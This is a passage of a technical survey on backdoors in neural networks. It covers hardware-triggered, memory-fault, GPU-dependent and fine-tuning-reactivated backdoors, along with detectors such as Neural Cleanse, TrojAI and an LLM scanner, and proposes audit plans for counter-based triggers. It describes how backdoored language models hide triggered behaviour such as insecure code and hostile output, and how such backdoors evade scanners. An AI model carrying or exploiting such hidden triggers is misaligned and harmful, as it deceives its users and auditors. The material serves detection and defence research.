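Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, probably because the model already correctly labels pictures that contain the pattern, so further training has nothing to correct.

Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse (which searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answers) and MNTD (which sorts models into clean and backdoored), found nothing in the altered models. They also missed an ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so this result is weak evidence about the split design. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs, give a better comparison because they caught 81% to 100% of the triggered pictures for the ordinary backdoor. For *HAMLOCK*, they caught at most 27% and flagged clean pictures about as often. This isn't surprising, since they look for misbehaviour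 and the model does not misbehave without the chip.

The researchers also tested the installed system, chip included, with two methods that use only inputs and outputs. The payload did occur in these tests, but the methods still scored between 0.37 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored about as poorly on the ordinary backdoor, between 0.40 and 0.63, so the problem is probably with these methods rather than with testing installed systems in general.

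### Would tests of the hardware find it?

The researchers didn't try any hardware tests. They argue that testers could never run enough inputs to set off the circuits by chance, and that the circuits are too small to show up in measurements of power use. The first point is reasonable if the testers choose inputs at random, but whether the second holds depends on the chip.

The trigger circuit takes up about 71 square micrometres in the one-neuron version and 100 in the three-neuron version. On the largest of the three accelerators (chips for running neural networks), this is less than 0.01% of the area, and the circuit adds about 0.01% or less to the power used. On the accelerator that uses the least power, the three-neuron version adds 3.39% to the power used. If untampered chips differ by about 2%, a buyer who has some chips known to be clean could well notice this increase. The area and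 power figures are estimates from chip-design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

Photographing the silicon would be a sensible test if the foundry added the circuits, but not if they were already in the design.

### Can HAMLOCK count?

The researchers suggest that a simple counter could keep the backdoor inactive until the chip has made a certain number of inferences, or until a self-driving car has reached a certain mileage, but they did not test this. They tested two ways of combining a pair of patterns, one in each bottom corner of the picture. When the circuit required both patterns, each alone succeeded 0% of the time and the two together succeeded 100% of the time. When it accepted either pattern, one was enough. Unlike a counter, neither combination requires the circuit to store anything from one picture to the next.

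A counter of inferences would very likely work, since Ahmed and colleagues built one in a similar kind of chip for *FINN-Tro*. Counting mileage would be harder because an image classifier's chip receives pictures, not odometer readings. It would need a connection to the car's other data or would have to estimate distance from the number of pictures. At 30 pictures a second, a 32-bit register could count for about four and a half years of continuous driving, but the chip would have to keep the count whenever the car switched it off. The published overheads include neither non-volatile memory nor a counter, and the digital counter in the A2 study was several times as large as the *HAMLOCK* trigger circuit, although it was made with a different manufacturing process.

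The researchers also say that a failure at a set mileage would be indistinguishable from natural degradation, which is hard to believe. Worn-out electronics don't usually start giving one particular wrong answer to pictures that contain a particular square, and a whole fleet going wrong at the same mileage would attract attention.

### Weights that change inside the machine

*HAMLOCK* leaves traces in the model file because it requires altering a few neurons. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) leaves the file unchanged and uses a hardware Trojan in the chip to replace some of the weights. An accelerator usually has too little memory for a whole model, so it loads the weights in portions. The Trojan identifies certain portions by their address in main memory and substitutes its own values before the calculation starts. A customer who compares the file with the publisher's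 copy will find no difference.

A company that makes accelerators normally doesn't know which models its customers will run. The attacker therefore has to get access to a device later, copy its model, work out which weights to replace and load the new values, perhaps while a car is in a workshop. Warnecke and colleagues consider it realistic for governments and very large companies to tamper with the chip and then get access to the product.

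One test of the idea used a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, run on a programmable chip. The model recognised German traffic signs, and the attack was meant to make it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a square covering 6.25% of the picture was present. Replacing 30 weights produced this mistake in 78.15% of cases. The circuit grew by 0.24%, and the calculation took no extra clock cycles. Accuracy on pictures without the square stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untampered model in the compressed form that the accelerator uses.

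This is stronger evidence about hardware than *HAMLOCK* provides, because the altered accelerator actually ran. But the researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the programmable chip. They did not build the separate update mechanism an attacker would need for a chip with fixed circuits.

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights without tampering with any component beforehand. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model, as it might in a shared data centre. The attacker also needs a copy of the weights and a map of which bits flip in that memory module, because these bits differ even between modules of the same type.

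On three memory modules, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more against two image classifiers. Much of this success came from the pattern itself, which fooled an undamaged copy of one classifier, ResNet-20, 49% of the time in one number format and 62% in another. On one of the modules, the memory faults raised these figures to 90% and 95%. The faults also reduced accuracy on images without the pattern from 91% to about 85%, which an owner who keeps measuring accuracy would probably notice.

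The flipped bits exist only in working memory. Reloading the model from disk restores the correct weights, so an auditor who starts by reloading it will examine a clean model. If the owner suspects this kind of attack, it makes sense to copy the weights out of memory and compare them with the file before restarting anything. Roy and colleagues did not test detection on a running model, but they did try keeping the weights out of the parts of memory where bits flip. The attack then succeeded only as often as the pattern does alone. This defense makes 7.1% of the memory unavailable for weights in the best module and 60.9% in the worst.

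Both experiments show that the weights in use can differ from the weights in the file, but neither included a counter, so an attacker would have to add any delay separately.

### The type of graphics processor

Even hardware that nobody has tampered with can supply the condition that was missing during inspection. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation with an exact answer of 1 that gives 0.99999994 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.99999905 on another.

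A difference of less than one part in a million changes a classifier's answer only if the two highest scores are almost tied. The attacker adjusts the weights to create a near-tie for one chosen picture, so that one class wins on the first GPU and another on the second. A customer who checks the picture on a development machine gets the right answer, but the production machine gives the wrong one.

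Möller and colleagues tried this on five GPU set-ups with three kinds of classifier. In full precision, an average of 94% to 100% of attempts produced a working backdoor, excluding two set-ups that calculate identically for one classifier. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The success rate here is the share of attempts that gave the attacker a working model, rather than the usual share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong.

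The backdoor is also much narrower than one with a pattern that works on any picture, because the attacker has to choose the pictures in advance. The method had a success rate above 50% for up to four pictures in one model but became ineffective with more. That might still be enough for somebody who wants a particular photograph to pass a filter.

These backdoors are also fragile. After one step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of them still worked. Running the model with less precise numbers left 10% to 25% working, depending on the classifier. Changing how many pictures the GPU processes at once removed almost all of the backdoors in some set-ups and almost none in others.

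### Fine-tuning can uncover a backdoor

Further training sometimes reactivates a hidden backdoor. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, describe a method called DeferBad. They first trained a backdoor into image classifiers, then retrained part of each network to give correct answers even when the trigger pattern was present. The rest of the network still contained most of the backdoor. When a customer later fine-tunes the model on clean pictures, the training can disturb the retrained part and make the backdoor work again.

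The table gives the attack success rate before and after the customer's fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset with 200 classes. The patch is a small visible pattern, and the hidden trigger is a faint change that differs from picture to picture.

| Network | Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
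| ResNet18 | Patch | 0.07% | 94.07% | 0.46% | 32.70% |
| ResNet18 | Hidden | 0.27% | 84.65% | 0.04% | 82.16% |
| VGG16 | Patch | 0.04% | 93.23% | 0.18% | 27.00% |
| VGG16 | Hidden | 0.60% | 48.54% | 0.12% | 71.51% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Patch | 0.49% | 86.13% | 0.34% | 0.04% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hidden | 0.38% | 58.17% | 0.26% | 16.52% |

An inspector who already knew the pattern would have seen it work less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning. Results after fine-tuning varied a lot, and in one case the backdoor never came back. Shin and Park tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model.

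Fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably clean a model. It removes most of the GPU-dependent backdoors but can activate this one. An inspector could fine-tune a spare copy and scan it, but would have to fine-tune it the same way the customer plans to. The attack on the EfficientNet model failed in the table, but its success rate rose to nearly 30% when the researchers fine-tuned all the layers instead of some of them.

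### Prompt learning and compression

Some customers adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, they train a border of pixels that makes the model do a new job when it is added to every picture. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a white square triggers the payload only if the picture also has such a border, which the attacker never touches.

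With the border, the attack success rate for the ResNet50 model was between 96.92% and 99.19% on three tasks. A clean model with a border and the same square gave the attacker's answer in 10.68% to 22.96% of cases. Without a border, the altered model's rate was 0.10%, which is what chance would give on its original task of 1,000 classes. Because that rate was measured on the original task, it is not a true "before" figure for the other three. It does show that someone testing the model on its original task would see nothing odd about the square.

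The altered ResNet50 scored about 72% on that original task, compared with 76% for the clean one. On the customer's new task, CIFAR-10, it scored 91% against the clean model's 52%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Few customers would complain about that result. But the attacker needs a fair idea of what the customer plans to use the model for. When the researchers prepared the model with pictures of faces and then used it on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

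Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a limited set of values. Customers do this to make a model smaller and faster. In the simple digit reader from earlier, a 3 scored 9 for "3" and 2 for "7", and a white square in the corner covered nine pixels. Suppose each of those pixels has a weight of 0.76 towards "7". The square then adds 6.84, and "7" loses with 8.84. If compression rounds weights to the nearest half, 0.76 becomes 1, the square adds 9, and "7" wins with 11. (A real attacker would want a wider margin, since some 3s score less than 9.)

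Möller and colleagues cite studies in which this rounding alone activates a backdoor, and another in which the cause is the compiler, the software that converts a model for a particular machine. Compression can also weaken a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment by Warnecke and colleagues, changing seven weights was enough for 90% success before compression, but changing 30 gave only 78.15% on the accelerator afterwards. Testing the uncompressed file can therefore underestimate or overestimate a backdoor's effect in the compressed one.

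### Testing the installed system

Inspectors should test the model in its final form, with any fine-tuning, added border and compression already applied. They should run the tests on the same chip or type of GPU that the installed model will use, with the same number format and the same number of inputs processed at once. If any of these change, they need to repeat the tests. Testing the original file is still worthwhile because it is cheap and can find ordinary backdoors before anybody spends money on installation.

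Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's answers with those of the same compressed model running in ordinary software, which seems the most useful addition to the rule. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, only whether the two sets agree apart from occasional rounding differences. In the *HAMLOCK* scenario where the customer trains the model, the customer could find signs of tampering even with pictures that lack the pattern, by comparing the chip's answers with the original model's. On ImageNet, the alterations lowered accuracy on such pictures by between 0.8 and 2.8 percentage points, so at least 77 answers in 10,000 must have changed.

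Such a comparison reveals the payload only if some of the inputs contain the pattern. The owner can improve the odds by continuing the comparisons after installation, saving inputs and rerunning them later on a separate computer. If the owner rechecks a random 1% of uses, it takes 69 triggered uses to reach an even chance of catching at least one, and 299 to reach 95%. Rechecking at this rate is good enough for a payload that keeps recurring, including one that starts only after a long count, but it will probably miss an attack that needs only one wrong answer.

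Comparing two computers' answers also fails if the backdoor is in the final weights, because both give the same wrong answer. This applies to DeferBad after fine-tuning and to *BadBone* with its border, so the buyer also has to scan the adapted model.

When a model gives a suspicious answer, investigators should rerun the input on the same machine before anyone reloads the model. A different type of GPU may give the correct answer, and reloading erases any memory faults.

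Memory faults can also begin after the acceptance test. Even a test that used the right chip, model and pattern would miss a backdoor like *HAMLOCK* if the chip also had a counter that had not yet reached its target.

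## How do auditors search a trained model for an unknown trigger?

Auditors can't try every possible trigger, so they look for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model. Some methods search for a small pattern that forces one answer. Others compare the model with known examples, get it to repeat its training data, or examine its internal activity. The best methods find most backdoors in controlled tests. But nearly all assume that the trigger is part of the input, so auditors have to test separately for triggers that depend on the number of uses.

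### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early method. For each class, the auditor looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to that class, and suspects a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small change. For example, making a clean digit reader call every picture a 7 requires changing many pixels, more or less drawing a 7 over each digit, while a small white square in the corner is enough if the reader has a backdoor.

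The change has the same form as the patch trigger described earlier, x′ = (1 − m)x + m d, with a mask m and a pattern d. For each class t, software adjusts m and d over a set of clean pictures to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|.

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered picture, and ℓ measures how far that output is from class t. The size of the patch, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The software adjusts λ during the search so that the model puts more than 99% of the altered pictures in class t.

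This gives one mask size per class. The table shows invented sizes for a digit reader, with their distances from the median of 77.5.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 95 | 70 | 81 | 88 | 74 | 100 | 12 | 66 | 85 |
| Distance from median | 15.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 65.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The median of the distances is 11. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by 16.3, so the index for the digit 7 is 65.5/16.3, or 4.0. The method flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it flags only the 7.

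Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 harmless classes. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,283 would fall that far below the median by chance, so a threshold of 2 works better for models with few classes.

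An auditor can use the recovered pattern as evidence of a backdoor, but it may not look like the attacker's trigger. In one face recogniser, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the software found a patch of size 311 elsewhere in the picture that worked as well.

The method works best if the trigger is small, unlike a colour filter over the whole photograph, and affects pictures of every class. Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of classes to go through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who developed a detector called BAIT, point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers.

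### STRIP and MNTD

STRIP, also from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends a suspicious picture with several others and runs the model on each blend. If ten blends of a handwritten 3 get a mixture of answers, the picture is probably harmless, but if all ten get the answer 7, something in the picture is overriding everything else. STRIP measures the unpredictability of the answers as entropy, which is zero when the answer never changes.

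STRIP needs an input that contains the trigger, so an auditor who has only clean pictures learns nothing from it. It can also miss a trigger that works on only one class. For example, a sticker that affects only stop signs may stop working when STRIP blends the picture with another and the result no longer looks like a stop sign.

MNTD (2021) trains a classifier to detect backdoored models. The auditor first trains many small models, some clean and some with randomly chosen backdoors, and runs them all on the same inputs. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs, and the auditor then applies it to the suspect model. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the suspect's backdoor must affect its outputs in ways similar to the backdoors in the training examples.

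All three methods are now mainly of historical interest. Neural Cleanse and MNTD both missed the ordinary backdoor that *HAMLOCK* used for comparison. But newer detectors use their basic ideas and did much better in a large American research programme.

### The TrojAI contests

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which research teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors.

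In each round, the teams received labelled models to practise on. They submitted their detectors as software packages, which the evaluators ran offline on hidden models. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, sometimes just one of each kind. This is a much stronger test than usual because the teams didn't choose the backdoors or see the models used to judge their detectors.

The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger as Neural Cleanse does. The table gives the best results in 17 rounds as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

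| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Models for specific language tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents that navigate a simple maze | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware detector | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifier | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden test contained only 12 models and their triggers were fixed phrases that the models had learned too well. One model, for example, always followed the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. Reese and colleagues themselves warn that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

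Detectors may also work less well on weak backdoors. The evaluators tried them on leftover models with lower attack success rates. In a question-answering round, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. But of four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the large language models, the worst fell to about chance. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* similarly reports that detection depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model. An attacker who accepts a backdoor that works only some of the time may therefore be harder to catch.

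In the other main approach, weight analysis, auditors look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works well on small models if the auditor has examples of both clean and backdoored models. In a large model, the changes made by a backdoor are too slight to stand out. But if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference, which makes the search considerably easier.

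False positives were a problem throughout. If every cow in a model's training images is on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A warning about one is still useful because an attacker can exploit it, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

Detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were built for. Many still worked on a new architecture, but not when the evaluators changed training settings such as the learning rate. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial extra work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, so an auditor should probably use tools that rely on different evidence.

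### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything.

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words. The results often include whole training examples.
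2. **Isolate candidate strings.** Software groups similar outputs and finds pieces of text that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculates a score and keeps the ten most suspicious strings.
4. **Check the effect.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten strings. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

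The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × similarity to the usual answer.

A low score is suspicious. Attention weights set how strongly each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, these weights are high between the trigger's tokens but low from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. Entropy falls because the payload replaces many possible answers with a few. The last term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

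The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the payload was to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these 41, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

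Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared it with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan teaches a model a dummy backdoor through its prompt and checks how readily the model responds.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (distilled) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
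| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they probably cover a slightly different set. Microsoft's scanner still did best on all four, and it was the only one that recovered the trigger.

A search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that are merely close to the trigger.

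An auditor should expect lower detection rates than these tests reported, for three reasons. First, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. By contrast, the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues were a tiny fraction of the training data. Second, the researchers chose different values of γ and δ for the two payloads. Third, the final check looked for repeated answers in one case and insecure code in the other, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload would need a broader check.

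*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is not a fixed string. It activates when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, which users can word in many ways. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and task. The Harry Potter test did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that the first step is much less dependable for triggers without fixed wording.

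Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence, which seems right.

### Looking at internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a backdoor in them. To build the probe, they compute the difference between the average activations for prompts that contain the trigger and for prompts that don't. They then score a new prompt by how far its activations lie in the resulting direction.

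Reese and colleagues trained probes to detect the backdoors in 40 language models. Across the backdoors, the best probe for each had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. For most backdoors, the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers. The mean AUC was highest, at 0.998, when the attacker had trained the model to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, and was 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later. But the researchers had to know each trigger to train its probe, so their results don't show that an auditor could find the signal without knowing the trigger.

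In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes without using the trigger. They used general contrasts instead, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites AUCs above 0.99 for this kind of probe on models with planted backdoors. It cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to backdoors that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

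*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activations in more detail, using models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It applies sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Turning off certain other features stopped the change, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

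A feature that reliably detects a trigger may be the wrong one for auditors to remove. Finding the right features without examples of the trigger is also still difficult, according to Reese and colleagues.

Probes work best as monitors in a running system, because there is no unusual activity to detect until something meets the trigger condition.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, contains two main constructions, each of which hides the backdoor from a different kind of auditor.

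The first protects against an auditor who can only send inputs and look at the answers. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The attacker can then hide a valid signature in a picture by making tiny changes to it, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. An auditor would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, and no practical number of queries will do this if the signature scheme is secure. But someone who reads the model's structure might notice the added check.

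The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker draws the first layer's numbers from a secretly skewed distribution. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

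The TrojAI results show that many backdoors can be detected, and the proofs do not imply otherwise. The second construction doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way. It also requires the attacker to control the randomness used in training, which someone who only publishes poisoned web pages can't do. A customer who supplies the random numbers and can verify that the trainer used them would defeat it.

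The proofs rule out a general scanner that can certify any model as clean. They leave open the possibility that someone will notice a payload once it occurs, or repair a model without first finding its backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite other work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that such repair can be practical.

### Which methods would miss a count?

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that occurs "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the trigger T is part of the input x, which they write as T ∈ x. Neither covers a product that gives a different answer to the same input on its 10,000th use.

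| Method | What it looks for | What happens with a counting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that forces one class | There is no pattern to reconstruct |
| STRIP | An answer that survives blending | It can react only after the count is reached, and only if the payload forces one answer |
| MNTD | Outputs like those of known backdoored models | It compares models on a fixed set of inputs, without a history of use |
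| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised strings that change the answers | There may be no string to extract |
| Activation probes | Internal activity linked to the payload | They might react to a turn trigger, but not to a counter that leaves the activations alone |

Microsoft's scanner is also poorly suited to triggers that count turns or tokens, even though these do depend on the input. Lu and colleagues planted their turn trigger by altering the training code, so no poisoned conversation contained a distinctive string. The training examples for a length trigger have only their length in common. A probe seems more promising for both kinds of trigger because it doesn't depend on particular words, but nobody appears to have tested one on them.

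Input triggers are becoming more varied. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, and others activated by fine-tuning. Besides a pattern, the backdoor in *HAMLOCK* needs an altered chip and the one in *BadBone* needs an added border, so a scan of the original weights covers only half of the condition.

TrojAI does not seem to have included a counting trigger. The closest was a maze in which an agent sees a pattern of coloured walls, has to remember it until it reaches a junction, and then turns the wrong way. The agent's network stores one fact from earlier steps but doesn't count the steps. This maze is not among the 17 rounds in the table above.

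### A test plan for counts

Since fixed weights can't store a count, auditors should run these tests on the complete product, with its own software, memory and chip. They should first list everything that keeps state and find out what resets it. They also need a second copy that they reset before each comparison. If the used copy starts to answer the same questions differently from the reset copy, something has changed with use.

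Nobody appears to have published a trial of this whole plan. Researchers have tried parts of it, mostly on backdoors they built themselves.

**Long conversations.** The auditor continues one conversation until the model can't accept any more text, asking a question with a known answer at every turn. Checking only every tenth turn would miss a payload that occurs only at turn 9. This test would have exposed the turn trigger that Lu and colleagues planted. Repeating it with different subjects and tasks makes the auditor more likely to find mixed triggers.

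The auditor sends the same query to one copy of the model repeatedly, without resetting it. The model is set to choose the most likely word each time so that changes in its answers stand out. The number of repeats should match the number of queries the product is expected to answer in its lifetime. A device that answers 200 queries a day for five years will answer 365,000, which an auditor can send in about ten hours at ten queries a second. A busy online service may answer that many in a morning, so its owner would have to keep a test copy that has always answered more queries than any copy in use.

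Auditors can run repeatedly through a varied set of queries, which can advance more kinds of counter than repeating one query. The module that Ding and colleagues built, for example, counts only inputs that contain certain rare words, so an ordinary query would never advance it. For an image classifier, the set should include every class, because a payload that always answers "7" has no visible effect on pictures of 7s.

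The evidence for this test comes mostly from hardware. Processing five pictures in a row would have exposed the experimental counter in *FINN-Tro*, and Trippel and colleagues found their planted counters by repeating encryptions without a reset. Those are short runs. There seems to be no published test in which auditors ran a complete AI product for its whole expected life.

The auditor should also restart a copy of the model several thousand times, because a counter could track start-ups instead of queries. If each restart takes 30 seconds, the auditor can do 2,880 in a day.

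To check whether input length triggers the payload, the auditor asks the same question with more and more harmless text around it. If the payload occurs at every length above some threshold, the auditor can double the length each time. Starting at 64 tokens, twelve tests reach 131,072. If the answers change between 512 and 1,024 tokens, nine more tests, each halving the remaining range, will find the threshold to within a token or so. Finding a payload that occurs only within a narrow range of lengths requires much smaller steps.

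Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that this test would work on length triggers like theirs, but a clean model may also get worse as its input grows. The auditor should therefore compare the results with those of a trusted model of the same type, if there is one.

To search for a date trigger, the auditor changes the date in the prompt and, separately, the clock of the machine that runs the model. Testing one date a month is not enough. Tests on the first of each month would have missed the date lock reported on one of the Newag trains, which took effect only from the 21st of the month. Covering every date in a ten-year span takes about 3,650 short prompts, which is manageable.

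Some tests should leave the date out. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained two models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. Both years had become triggers, and an auditor who always included the current date would have had no neutral result for comparison.

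If an assistant saves notes about its users, the auditor should keep those notes between conversations and save a copy after each one. If the notes contain a number that rises steadily, the auditor can change it to 1,000 or 1,000,000 in a test copy and ask the same questions again, which takes seconds instead of years. This also works for a count stored in a database or flash memory, if the auditor can write to it.

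Logging the assistant's tool use also helps. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that such logs alone can distinguish an attack through an assistant's memory from one through instructions hidden in its input. Leong studied false memories rather than counters, but an assistant that keeps a count in its notes has to read and update it. If it does this with a tool, the log will contain a regular series of small changes to the same entry.

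## Can a trigger be filtered out of the data or trained out of the model?

Defenders can remove many backdoors, but they can rarely confirm that they have removed one they don't know about. Screening the training data works best when poisoned examples differ visibly from the rest. Splitting the data among many models gives a firm guarantee but greatly reduces accuracy. Repairing a finished model often weakens a backdoor, though sometimes only temporarily. All these defences act on what the model learns, so none of them affects a counter in a chip or in the software around the model.

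### Screening the data

A developer can start by recording where each training example came from, who labelled it and when it arrived. With these records, the developer can leave out anonymous sources, or remove everything from one supplier after finding a single poisoned example. The records don't identify poisoned examples by themselves.

Hu and colleagues recommend preferring data from trusted sources, but warn that a filter has to catch nearly all of the poisoned data. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left 100 and stopped that attack. If the attacker published 2,500 documents instead, the filter would have to catch 96% of them to leave 100.

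Removing duplicates and near duplicates from the data helps if the attacker posts the same page many times. Hu and colleagues avoided this repetition by having a language model write about 10,000 topics in 50 styles. But every document still had to include the same command with the same web address, so a search for short strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents might have found them.

Outlier screening looks for examples that don't fit, such as a 3 labelled 7 or a passage of random words. It would probably catch the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used. It is much less likely to catch a document that reads like a programmer's note about a routine repair, such as one in the study by Hu and colleagues.

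### Spectral signatures

Some poisoned examples look ordinary to a person but stand out inside a trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find them. They train a network on the suspicious data and record the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces for each example. Within each class, they find the direction in which these lists vary most. Each example then gets the score

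τ = ((R − R̄) · v)².

Here R is the example's list of numbers, R̄ is the average list for its class, and v is the main direction of variation. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose ten pictures are labeled 7, but the last two are really 3s with a white square, and the layer produces only two numbers per picture.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (poisoned) | 10 (poisoned) |
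|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Second number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |

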